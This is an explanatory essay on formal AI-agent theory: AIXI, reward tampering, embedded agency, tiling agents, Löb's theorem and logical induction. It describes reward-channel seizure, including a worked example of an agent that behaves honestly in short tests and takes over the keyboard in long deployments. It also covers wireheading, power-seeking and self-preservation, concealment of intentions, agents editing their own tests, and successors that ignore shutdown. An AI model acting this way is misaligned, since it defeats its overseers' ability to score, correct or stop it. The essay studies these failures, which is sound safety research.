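AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and treats every computer program as a hypothesis about it. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter combined a theory of prediction with a theory of decision and argued that the result was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI is probably the best-known product of unbounded analysis. Safety researchers have used it both as a stand-in for a very capable machine and as an example of what such models leave out.

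### Solomonoff induction

AIXI predicts by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses a universal computer, which can run any program, given a random program with each bit chosen by a coin flip. Solomonoff defined the probability of some data as the probability that this computer's output begins with that data. The flips produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand tries and a 20-bit program about once in a million.

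To predict the next digit, one discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the weight of those that print 0. After 010101, a short program that repeats "01" has far more weight than a longer one that prints the same six digits and then only ones, but the longer program keeps some weight until the data contradict it.

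Solomonoff proved that this works well. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution, and the shortest program for that distribution has K bits. Then the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities, over an infinite sequence, is at most ½ ln 2 × K plus a constant. For K = 1,000, that is about 347 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, even over an infinite sequence. The predictor needs no information about the source except that it is computable.

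### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas AIXI's actions affect what it sees next. In each cycle, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. A hypothesis is now a program q that reads the actions and prints the observations and rewards. If the agent's life lasts m cycles, its action in cycle k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

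This is the version in Hutter (2012), *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and it is easiest to read from the right:

- U is the universal computer, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output of program q when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ.
- The last sum covers every program that prints exactly the observations and rewards in question, and each adds 2^(−ℓ(q)). The first k − 1 cycles have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong adds nothing.
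- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ before the bracket averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then.
- "arg max" means that the formula returns the action that begins the best plan, and not the plan's value.

The result is a tree much like Shannon's for chess, with a weighted average over programs in place of the opponent's best reply.

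For example, suppose that only two programs fit the agent's experience so far, and that the agent can pull a left or a right lever in each cycle. Program A is 3 bits long, and in it the left lever always gives a reward of 5 and the right lever always gives 0. Program B is 5 bits long and differs only in that the right lever gives 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, so A gets a probability of 0.8 and B gets 0.2.

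With one cycle left, the left lever gives a reward of 5 and the right lever an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent pulls the left one. With ten cycles left, pulling the left lever every time gives a total of 50. If the agent tries the right lever first, it will probably get nothing, which eliminates B, and then get 45 from the left lever. But if the right lever gives 10, this eliminates A, and the agent gets 100 in total by continuing to pull it. The expected total is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 100 = 56, which is more than 50, so the agent tries the right lever first simply to maximize its total expected reward, without any built-in preference for exploring.

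In this example, the agent tries the right lever only if the number of cycles left is greater than the ratio of the weights. At a ratio of 4 to 1, it needs at least five cycles. If program B were one bit longer, the ratio would be 8 to 1 and the agent would need at least nine cycles. If it never tries the right lever, it never finds out which program is correct, because both predict the same reward for the left one.

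### The cost of removing the computing limit

No computer, however large, can run AIXI. Calculating the weights exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print the right output and which will run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can tell them apart. There is a procedure whose answer eventually settles on AIXI's action, but no one can ever be sure that it has settled.

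Hutter therefore also designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must propose an action and estimate its future reward. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof, but it excludes programs that act well without one.

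The running time per cycle is of the order of 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and each program takes a microsecond, one cycle could take about 40 quadrillion years. Each extra bit doubles this time. The search for proofs adds a set-up time of the order of p × 2^p for proofs of p bits, and p is typically much larger than l. Hutter thought a direct implementation would be possible at best for toy environments.

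Hutter presented AIXI as progress because it reduced the problem of AI to one of computation. However, much of what people mean by intelligence lies in solving that computational problem. A real agent has to decide which hypotheses to ignore and when to stop thinking, and AIXI never faces either decision. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that probability theory assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent already knows the fiftieth digit of π, so the model is no help with logical uncertainty.

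Researchers have built practical approximations of AIXI. The most powerful one in Hutter's 2012 survey, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses models from data compression instead of all programs, and samples the tree of possible futures instead of searching it fully. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. This showed that AIXI's combination of prediction and planning could work on a small scale, but the theorems about AIXI do not apply to MC-AIXI-CTW because they assume an agent that considers every computable world.

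### How the prior can ruin the agent

The lengths of 3 and 5 bits in the lever example depend on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal computer. This choice barely matters for Solomonoff's predictor, because translating a program into another language adds only a fixed number of bits, so the number of errors changes only by a constant. In 2000, Hutter wrote that AIXI also depended "(slightly)" on the choice.

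*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of universal computer can determine how AIXI behaves. The proof applies to any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It uses a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Some universal computer gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

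While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no observation changes their relative probabilities. If ε is 0.1, hell keeps a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. Deviating yields no reward in hell and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. The agent will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from it. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior could keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right.

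The rigged computer does not look extreme by the usual measure. With ε at 0.1, any program for the ordinary computer needs only four extra bits to run on it. And since the policy can be any computable one, some versions of AIXI score as close as one likes to the worst possible agent. The claims that AIXI was optimal suffered accordingly:

| Claim | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | True of every policy |
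| Highest Legg–Hutter intelligence | The highest average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more | Depends on the universal computer; for some choices, doing nothing scores almost the maximum |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | In every computable environment, the agent's prospects approach the best possible | No agent achieves it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The same, but only on average over time | AIXI fails, but an agent that explores more can achieve it |

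To prove the first result, we take any two policies and find the first point at which they act differently. We then construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action at that point and 0 forever after the second's. The second policy does worse in this environment, so it can't do at least as well as the first in every environment.

A fair objection is that nobody would choose a computer with a hell built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural and hope they will help in the search for a natural choice, but the best-known attempt to define one failed. AIXI is also safe from this problem in special cases. For instance, no threat of hell can deter it if it cares only about the next reward. But the underlying weakness doesn't depend on a deliberately bad choice of computer. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting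 rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior, avoids whatever the prior makes look dangerous, and never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior.

BayesExp meets the last standard in the table by adding exploration, but it sometimes takes actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. This is tolerable in a game that can be restarted, but it is a serious drawback in a powerful machine that acts in the world. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap that it cannot escape, because inside the trap its poor results are the best available. Uncertainty about what an action will do is sometimes a good safety reason to avoid it, and none of these definitions distinguishes that caution from dogma.

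### Seizing the reward channel

AIXI receives its reward as a number alongside its observations, so the reward has the same weakness as the breakable scoring box in Soares's thought experiment. Suppose the designers want a clean room, and a supervisor watches the room and types a score between 0 and 1. Until the agent can reach the keyboard, the data will fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the room and the hypothesis that it depends on what someone types. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

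Whether seizing the keyboard is the better choice then depends on the rewards, the risk of failure and the number of cycles left. Suppose honest cleaning earns 0.7 per cycle. Taking over the keyboard takes 20 cycles without reward and then earns 1 per cycle, but has a 10 per cent chance of failing and leaving the agent with no reward from then on. With 50 cycles left, the expected reward is 35 for cleaning and 27 for the takeover. With 1,000 left, it is 700 for cleaning and 882 for the takeover. The takeover becomes the better choice once more than 90 cycles remain, so the same agent would clean honestly throughout a short test and seize the keyboard in a long deployment. If cleaning earned 0.95 per cycle, it would be the better choice however many cycles remained.

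*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studied this problem with agents modelled closely on AIXI. Each agent had a "delusion box" that let it change its own inputs in any way it chose. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a version on a small grid. When the agent steps on one particular tile, it can replace every later reward with the largest number available, about 10^16, which is far more than it could earn by playing as intended. Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would lead to an early death and little reward in the long run. That reasoning applies only to tampering that shortens the agent's life, and an agent seeking long-term reward would have reason to tamper if it could do so safely.

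Tampering with the reward channel also gives the agent a reason to protect itself afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the possibility of tampering later would lead a capable reward-maximiser to preserve itself, gather power and hide its intentions, since someone could otherwise take the channel back.

Researchers have tried to fix this by changing what the agent maximises. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. ("Wireheading" usually means an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal.) A score that the agent typed itself would not be evidence of what people value. This change is not enough by itself, so they also restrict the agent's actions with a rule based on its beliefs. With this rule, designers don't have to list every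 form of tampering in advance.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over its history of actions and observations instead of a reward. They do this partly because they think a reward-maximiser would seek power however people chose to hand out the rewards. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future matter very little. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time in cycle t is worth 1 − 1/t, waiting one more cycle is always better.

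Replacing the reward with a utility function over histories removes the reward channel but leaves the other input channels. A history records what the camera showed, not what was in the room, so an agent whose utility function favours images of clean rooms could hold a photograph of one in front of the lens. To avoid this, designers would need a utility function that either recognises such tricks from the history or refers to the room itself, and the second option leads back to the ontology identification problem.

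### An agent inside its world

The hypotheses in AIXI's formula describe everything except the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to rewrite their brain. Each "max" in the formula assumes that the agent will still be there to choose the best action in the corresponding cycle.

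If AIXI controlled a robot whose processor sat under a heavy shelf, its hypotheses could include the shelf falling, the camera going dark, or the rewards stopping. They could not include the fall changing how the agent chooses its later actions, because each hypothesis is a program that receives those actions as input. The agent might still learn to avoid the shelf if damage to its other parts had reduced its reward. But it would never have experienced the loss of its processor, and no hypothesis would represent what that loss would do.

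The closest thing to death in the theory is a program that stops printing. Whether the agent risks this can depend on how the modeller interprets the missing data. *Value Under Ignorance* gives an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending the data before the reward arrives. Rewards count for a half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on. With no reward after the data ends, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one could instead treat the missing data as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so the risky policy would then be worth 4/3 and the agent would choose it.

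Damage can also change an agent without stopping it. Orseau and Ring note in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that AIXI keeps a perfect record of its history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. AIXI also considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, a world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so guarantees that require the true environment to be among them no longer apply.

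In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat these as parts of a single problem of describing an agent that is smaller than its world and made of the same material. Such an agent can't store a complete model of its world, has no fixed boundary between itself and that world, and can modify itself. Even the idea of choosing the best action becomes unclear. Suppose an agent can take five dollars or ten, and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so the expected value of taking the five is 0/0, which is undefined.

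An agent that uses proofs can do worse. Suppose it takes the five if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it proves "if I take the ten, I get nothing", it takes the five. The statement is then true, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that an agent with enough time to search will find such a proof and always take the five. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its actions are inputs to its hypotheses, so it doesn't need to predict them.

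Several researchers have tried to move AIXI inside its world. The most direct method, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that in an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward, there are sequences of actions for which the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. But joint AIXI might never choose these worst-case sequences, and no one has yet proved that it fails. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to one lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment.

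Reflective AIXI, an earlier design from MIRI, gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to an oracle, which allows the hypotheses to include worlds containing similar agents. Wyeth and Hutter consider it excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because an algorithm can approximate it ever more closely. But it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about machines that improve themselves. At the other extreme, Orseau and Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a set of bits in the computation that runs the universe. That model seems to include every difficulty of being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be useful.

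### AIXI and real systems

AIXI has had little influence on how people build AI. In 2012, Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could do it. Researchers soon built single algorithms that learned dozens of such games, but these algorithms used neural networks. Developers now train leading models mainly to predict the next piece of text, which has more in common with Solomonoff's predictor than with the agent Hutter built around it.

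The argument about the reward channel applies more widely than the rest of the theory. It assumes an agent that plans to maximise its future reward signal and understands where the signal comes from, but the agent does not need unlimited computation or a universal prior. The main dispute is whether training produces such agents. Developers use rewards to adjust a network, but the resulting network need not have reward as its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a simple learner may merely associate high reward with the intended actions, but expects a smarter one to recognise that the two can be separated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the weaker claim that people can see how tampering would raise reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced system could not.

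The model also helps distinguish two easily confused failures. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contrasts wireheading with the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which designers specify the wrong thing and the reward function measures it correctly. If a cleaning robot hides dirt under a rug, a better specification might stop it. But no specification can stop a robot that types in its own score, so designers have to keep the scoring out of its reach.

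The assumption that the agent stands outside its world now fails in ordinary software. A coding agent with broad access to the computer it runs on can edit its own stored notes, change the tests that score its work or stop the process that runs it. Anyone applying a theorem about AIXI-like agents to such a system has to account for these abilities first.

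## Agents that prove their successors safe

AIXI's formula assumes that the same agent, unchanged, will make every later choice. A machine that can rewrite its own program, or build a better machine to replace it, breaks this assumption. Intuitively, such a machine should keep its goals through the change. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the reservoir never overflows. If it expects a successor with a different goal to let the reservoir overflow, it has a reason not to build that successor. But it still has to work out whether a particular successor would keep that goal.

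MIRI chose this problem partly because people could not safely leave it to machines. It ruled out the easy solution of simulating the successor, because that works only if the successor is weaker than its parent. A parent would also have little use for a successor whose every decision it could already work out.

The parent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, as Deep Blue's programmers did about their program. If they could have predicted its moves, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they knew how it chose moves and had good reason to expect strong ones. Soares and Fallenstein call the study of this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat Vingean reflection as a requirement for theorems in this area, meaning that the theorems must allow for a parent that cannot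 predict what its successor will do.

### A machine that acts only on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned the problem into a formal model. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their draft paper, describes tiling agents as agents that approve the construction of others very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The agents in the model are deterministic, know the rules of their environment and have unlimited time to search for proofs.

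The agent's rule is short. Let T be a formal proof system, such as the standard axioms for whole numbers (Peano arithmetic) plus a description of the dam, and let G be the statement that the reservoir never overflows. The agent takes an action a only if it finds a proof in T of

a → G

which means "if the agent does a, then G". If it finds no proof, it leaves the gates alone, and the example assumes that this is safe. Building a successor is one of the possible actions, so it needs a proof as well.

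Defenders of this strict rule pointed out that a self-improving machine might make many changes to itself. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, a million changes have about a 63 per cent chance of corrupting it. Informal judgement rarely achieves an error rate as low as one in a million. The rule also had a precedent in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it, an ordinary program runs the machine while another part searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would be an improvement.

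The agent rejects even an exact copy of itself. This is a more serious problem than rejecting some safe successors because they have no proof of safety, which would be a minor limitation.

### Löb's theorem

The parent would like to reason as follows about a successor that obeys the same rule:

1. The successor takes an action a only if T proves "a → G". The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's program.
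2. If T proves "a → G", then "a → G" is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, the reservoir will not overflow.

The parent cannot prove the second step. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", so the parent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "a → G". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A proof system T can prove that its own proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can also prove the statement itself. Let φ be the false statement "if the successor closes every gate during a flood, the reservoir will not overflow". If T proved that its proofs of φ were trustworthy, it would also prove φ, and any agent that used T would have permission to close the gates.

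The theorem looks too strong to be true, but its proof is short. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By a trick that goes back to Kurt Gödel, one can write a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". In symbols, ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. If T proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent. It also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give φ. T can follow this argument about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
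3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. T has therefore proved ψ, and so it proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The parent can still accept a particular proof. If the successor shows it a proof that opening gate three is safe, the parent can check each line and reach the same conclusion. But it cannot approve in advance all the proofs that the successor might find later. Checking them one by one would again mean simulating the successor.

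### Weaker successors and other repairs

The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that everything T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. An agent that uses T itself can approve no successor. Each generation can prove less than its parent, and even a trivial correction to the program uses up a level.

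Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contained two ways around this countdown. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes them, both produce an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can justify activating the next, without their deductive power ever falling below a set level. One of these, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, together with the axiom that whenever κ is above zero,

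□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)

so that whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Löb's argument fails here because it needs trust to return the same statement, and this axiom returns a slightly different one. The axiom is also safe to add. It makes no claim when κ is 0, and if it holds for one value of κ, it holds for the next.

Suppose the dam program now aims to keep the reservoir safe for κ more steps. Its successor acts only on proofs that the reservoir will be safe for κ more steps, from which the parent can conclude that it will be safe for κ − 1. Building the successor takes one step, which brings the total to κ, so the parent approves. Both agents use the same axioms. However, the parent proves only that the reservoir will be safe for some unspecified finite number of steps, not that it will be safe permanently.

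*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* proposed replacing κ with an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past infinity, in the hope that the agent could know its line of successors had no end. A reply pointed out that any descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at the first infinite ordinal can assign its successor a million or a trillion, but each later successor must get a smaller number.

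*Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces "provable" with "assertible", which roughly means that one is entitled to affirm the statement. A system with this notion can affirm that all its theorems are assertible, so each agent can activate the next without losing deductive power. However, it cannot add the rule that whatever is assertible is true, because Löb's argument would then apply to assertibility too. The parent can therefore show that it is entitled to affirm that the reservoir will be safe, but not that the reservoir will be safe. People often act on this basis, but the proof-based model was meant to provide a stronger guarantee.

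*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) removed a step from Löb's argument. Its agents never believe contradictions and need strong evidence for what they believe, but they do not always know what they know. They therefore lack the rule that leads from □ψ to □□ψ, and Löb's theorem cannot be derived without it. These assumptions describe people reasonably well, but they are harder to apply to the original agents, whose beliefs are exactly what they can prove, because any system that can do basic arithmetic can check its own proofs.

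### Limits on proof length

Real machines cannot search for proofs forever. Replacing the assumption of unlimited search with a single fixed limit on proof length removes the obstacle in principle. The parent can list every possible text up to that length, see which ones are proofs, and confirm that none of them proves anything harmful. But this is impractical even for short texts, since an alphabet of 30 symbols gives more than 10^147 texts of 100 characters. A usable argument therefore has to cover all limits at once.

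Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that such an argument runs into the same problem. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that a system proves, for every k, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where f(k) is the length limit. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, assuming an efficient way of encoding proofs, and this is a weak condition. Löb's argument works by discussing the limit inside a proof, and writing down a number takes far fewer characters than the number itself. Even 10^100 needs only about 332 binary digits.

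Limiting the successor's proof search does not remove the obstacle. In the dam example, suppose the successor searches only proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the false statement "if this successor closes every gate during a flood, the reservoir will not overflow". A parent that proved, for every k, that it could trust such a successor would also prove p(k) for every large k.

Critch mainly applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a more encouraging result. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate.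 It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement "the two FairBots cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate. Their code therefore implies □ₖp(k) → p(k), and p(k) follows by the theorem. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected both to run out of time and defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. An earlier program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so an extra comment in its opponent's code was enough to make it defect. FairBot can cooperate with differently written programs, and it still defects against any opponent that would defect against it.

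FairBot can safely rely on a proof of cooperation because finding the proof makes the programs cooperate, whereas proving that the reservoir is safe does not make it safe. The same theorem therefore helps agents that prove things about their own agreement but hinders agents that prove things about the outside world.

### Prices in place of proofs

Giving up certainty is more promising than limiting the search. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents do not maximise expected utility, and that the agents' proofs about the world would be no more reliable than statistical estimates. Any such proof depends on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's memory is accurate.

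According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. An agent that is only very confident in its successor's conclusions has not proved □φ → φ, which Löb's theorem requires as a premise. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. They would also need to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, such as what a known program will do, which is the problem of logical uncertainty.

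*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a way to do this. It describes a market in which every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every statement with a proof of at most n characters.

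The traders in this market are programs that read past prices and place orders. Their computing time may grow only polynomially with the number of days (as n² or n³, for example, but not 2ⁿ). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. By day 100 it is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

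A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute the prices of such a market for any deductive process. Many other good properties follow, because a market without them would be an opportunity for some trader:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
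- Prices match frequencies when nothing better is available. If shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them and gain about 10 cents on each. The price therefore approaches 10 cents, as long as no fast method predicts the digits.
- Prices respect logical relationships. Suppose the process proves that at least one of two statements is true, but can never prove either of them. A trader who buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, has spent $5 on a portfolio that is worth at least $10.

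The third property depends on how the market values shares that never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid only for published proofs, its prices would estimate whether statements are provable. Logical induction instead values a portfolio in every "world", meaning every way of labeling statements true or false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems proved so far. Unprovable statements can therefore have sensible prices, and the prices of a statement and its negation should add up to a dollar.

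Self-reference could still prevent the market from settling on a price. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is worth $1, so traders should buy, and at 50 cents it is worth nothing, so they should sell. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, so Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, as if the trader could read prices only to a limited precision. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

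### What a logical inductor can trust

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, but it learns from experience to rely on it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches $1 as n grows. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would manage this too. But logical inductors also learn to assign low prices to the consistency of inconsistent theories that a fast program can list, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find.

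The price of the general claim that arithmetic is consistent never reaches $1. The inductor avoids the obstacle by becoming confident about each case it meets without ever having a general proof of consistency, from which Löb's theorem would yield a contradiction. It also comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that its later price for a statement will be at least 90 cents, it prices the statement at about 90 cents or more today.

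Logical induction gives a much better account of self-trust than the countdown of weaker systems, but it does not solve the successor problem. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. The dam program has to decide about a particular successor on a particular day, and no theorem rules out its probabilities being badly wrong then. Logical induction also covers only beliefs, not how to choose actions or even what to think about next.

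The algorithm is also unusable in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day the algorithm takes some of the trading strategies from a list that eventually includes all the allowed ones, limits how much each can lose, adds up their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing. A computer could do this in principle, because every step is finite. But checking what a trader might lose means looking at every world that is still possible, and with 300 unsettled statements there can be 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90.

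### Successors that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* also models successors, but uses expected utility instead of proof. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The other agent can be a successor or the same machine at a later time. A design tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones in this sense.

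Whether this happens depends on how the agent makes decisions. In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that has seen the coin land heads gains nothing by paying, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser refuses. Before the toss, that agent would want to turn itself into one that pays, so its design does not tile.

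Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that this version tiles if results depend only on what an agent does, not on how it came to do it. Under that assumption, a program that rewrites itself to open the gates at noon does no better than one that just opens the gates at noon, so no policy that includes a rewrite can be strictly better than every policy without one.

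Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, which leaves it no later reasoning to trust. A real machine has to think again in each new situation. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses each response separately, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes with a probability of more than two-thirds that its other choice is red, it should press red now. Pressing green twice would pay double, so the agent has a reason to modify itself.

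Demski and colleagues then prove a tiling theorem for this version that does not require the agent to know its later actions, only that it will do whatever its decision rule recommends. The theorem needs several assumptions, including one that rules out coordination problems like the one with the buttons. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation, and it may not set off further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice exactly, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice will be. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it comes close to violating their requirement.

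That last assumption still requires unlimited computation, since a machine with limited time would often misjudge what its later thinking will achieve. Demski and colleagues want to remove this requirement by building on logical induction, but combining the two theories raises two problems. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for its own possible states of belief, but a sentence that lists all of an inductor's prices on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has priced by then. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction deals with the second problem by extending the prices to longer sentences in a consistent way, but the rest of the approach is conjecture.

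Even a complete tiling theorem would not show that the goal is good. A dam program with a badly written goal would pass that goal on just as faithfully, and could approve a successor that ignores a shutdown button if the goal did not mention the button. Demski and colleagues therefore also apply their definition of trust to people. A machine that trusted its operators in this sense would have no reason to interfere if they decided to change it or switch it off.

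## The shutdown button as a three-step model

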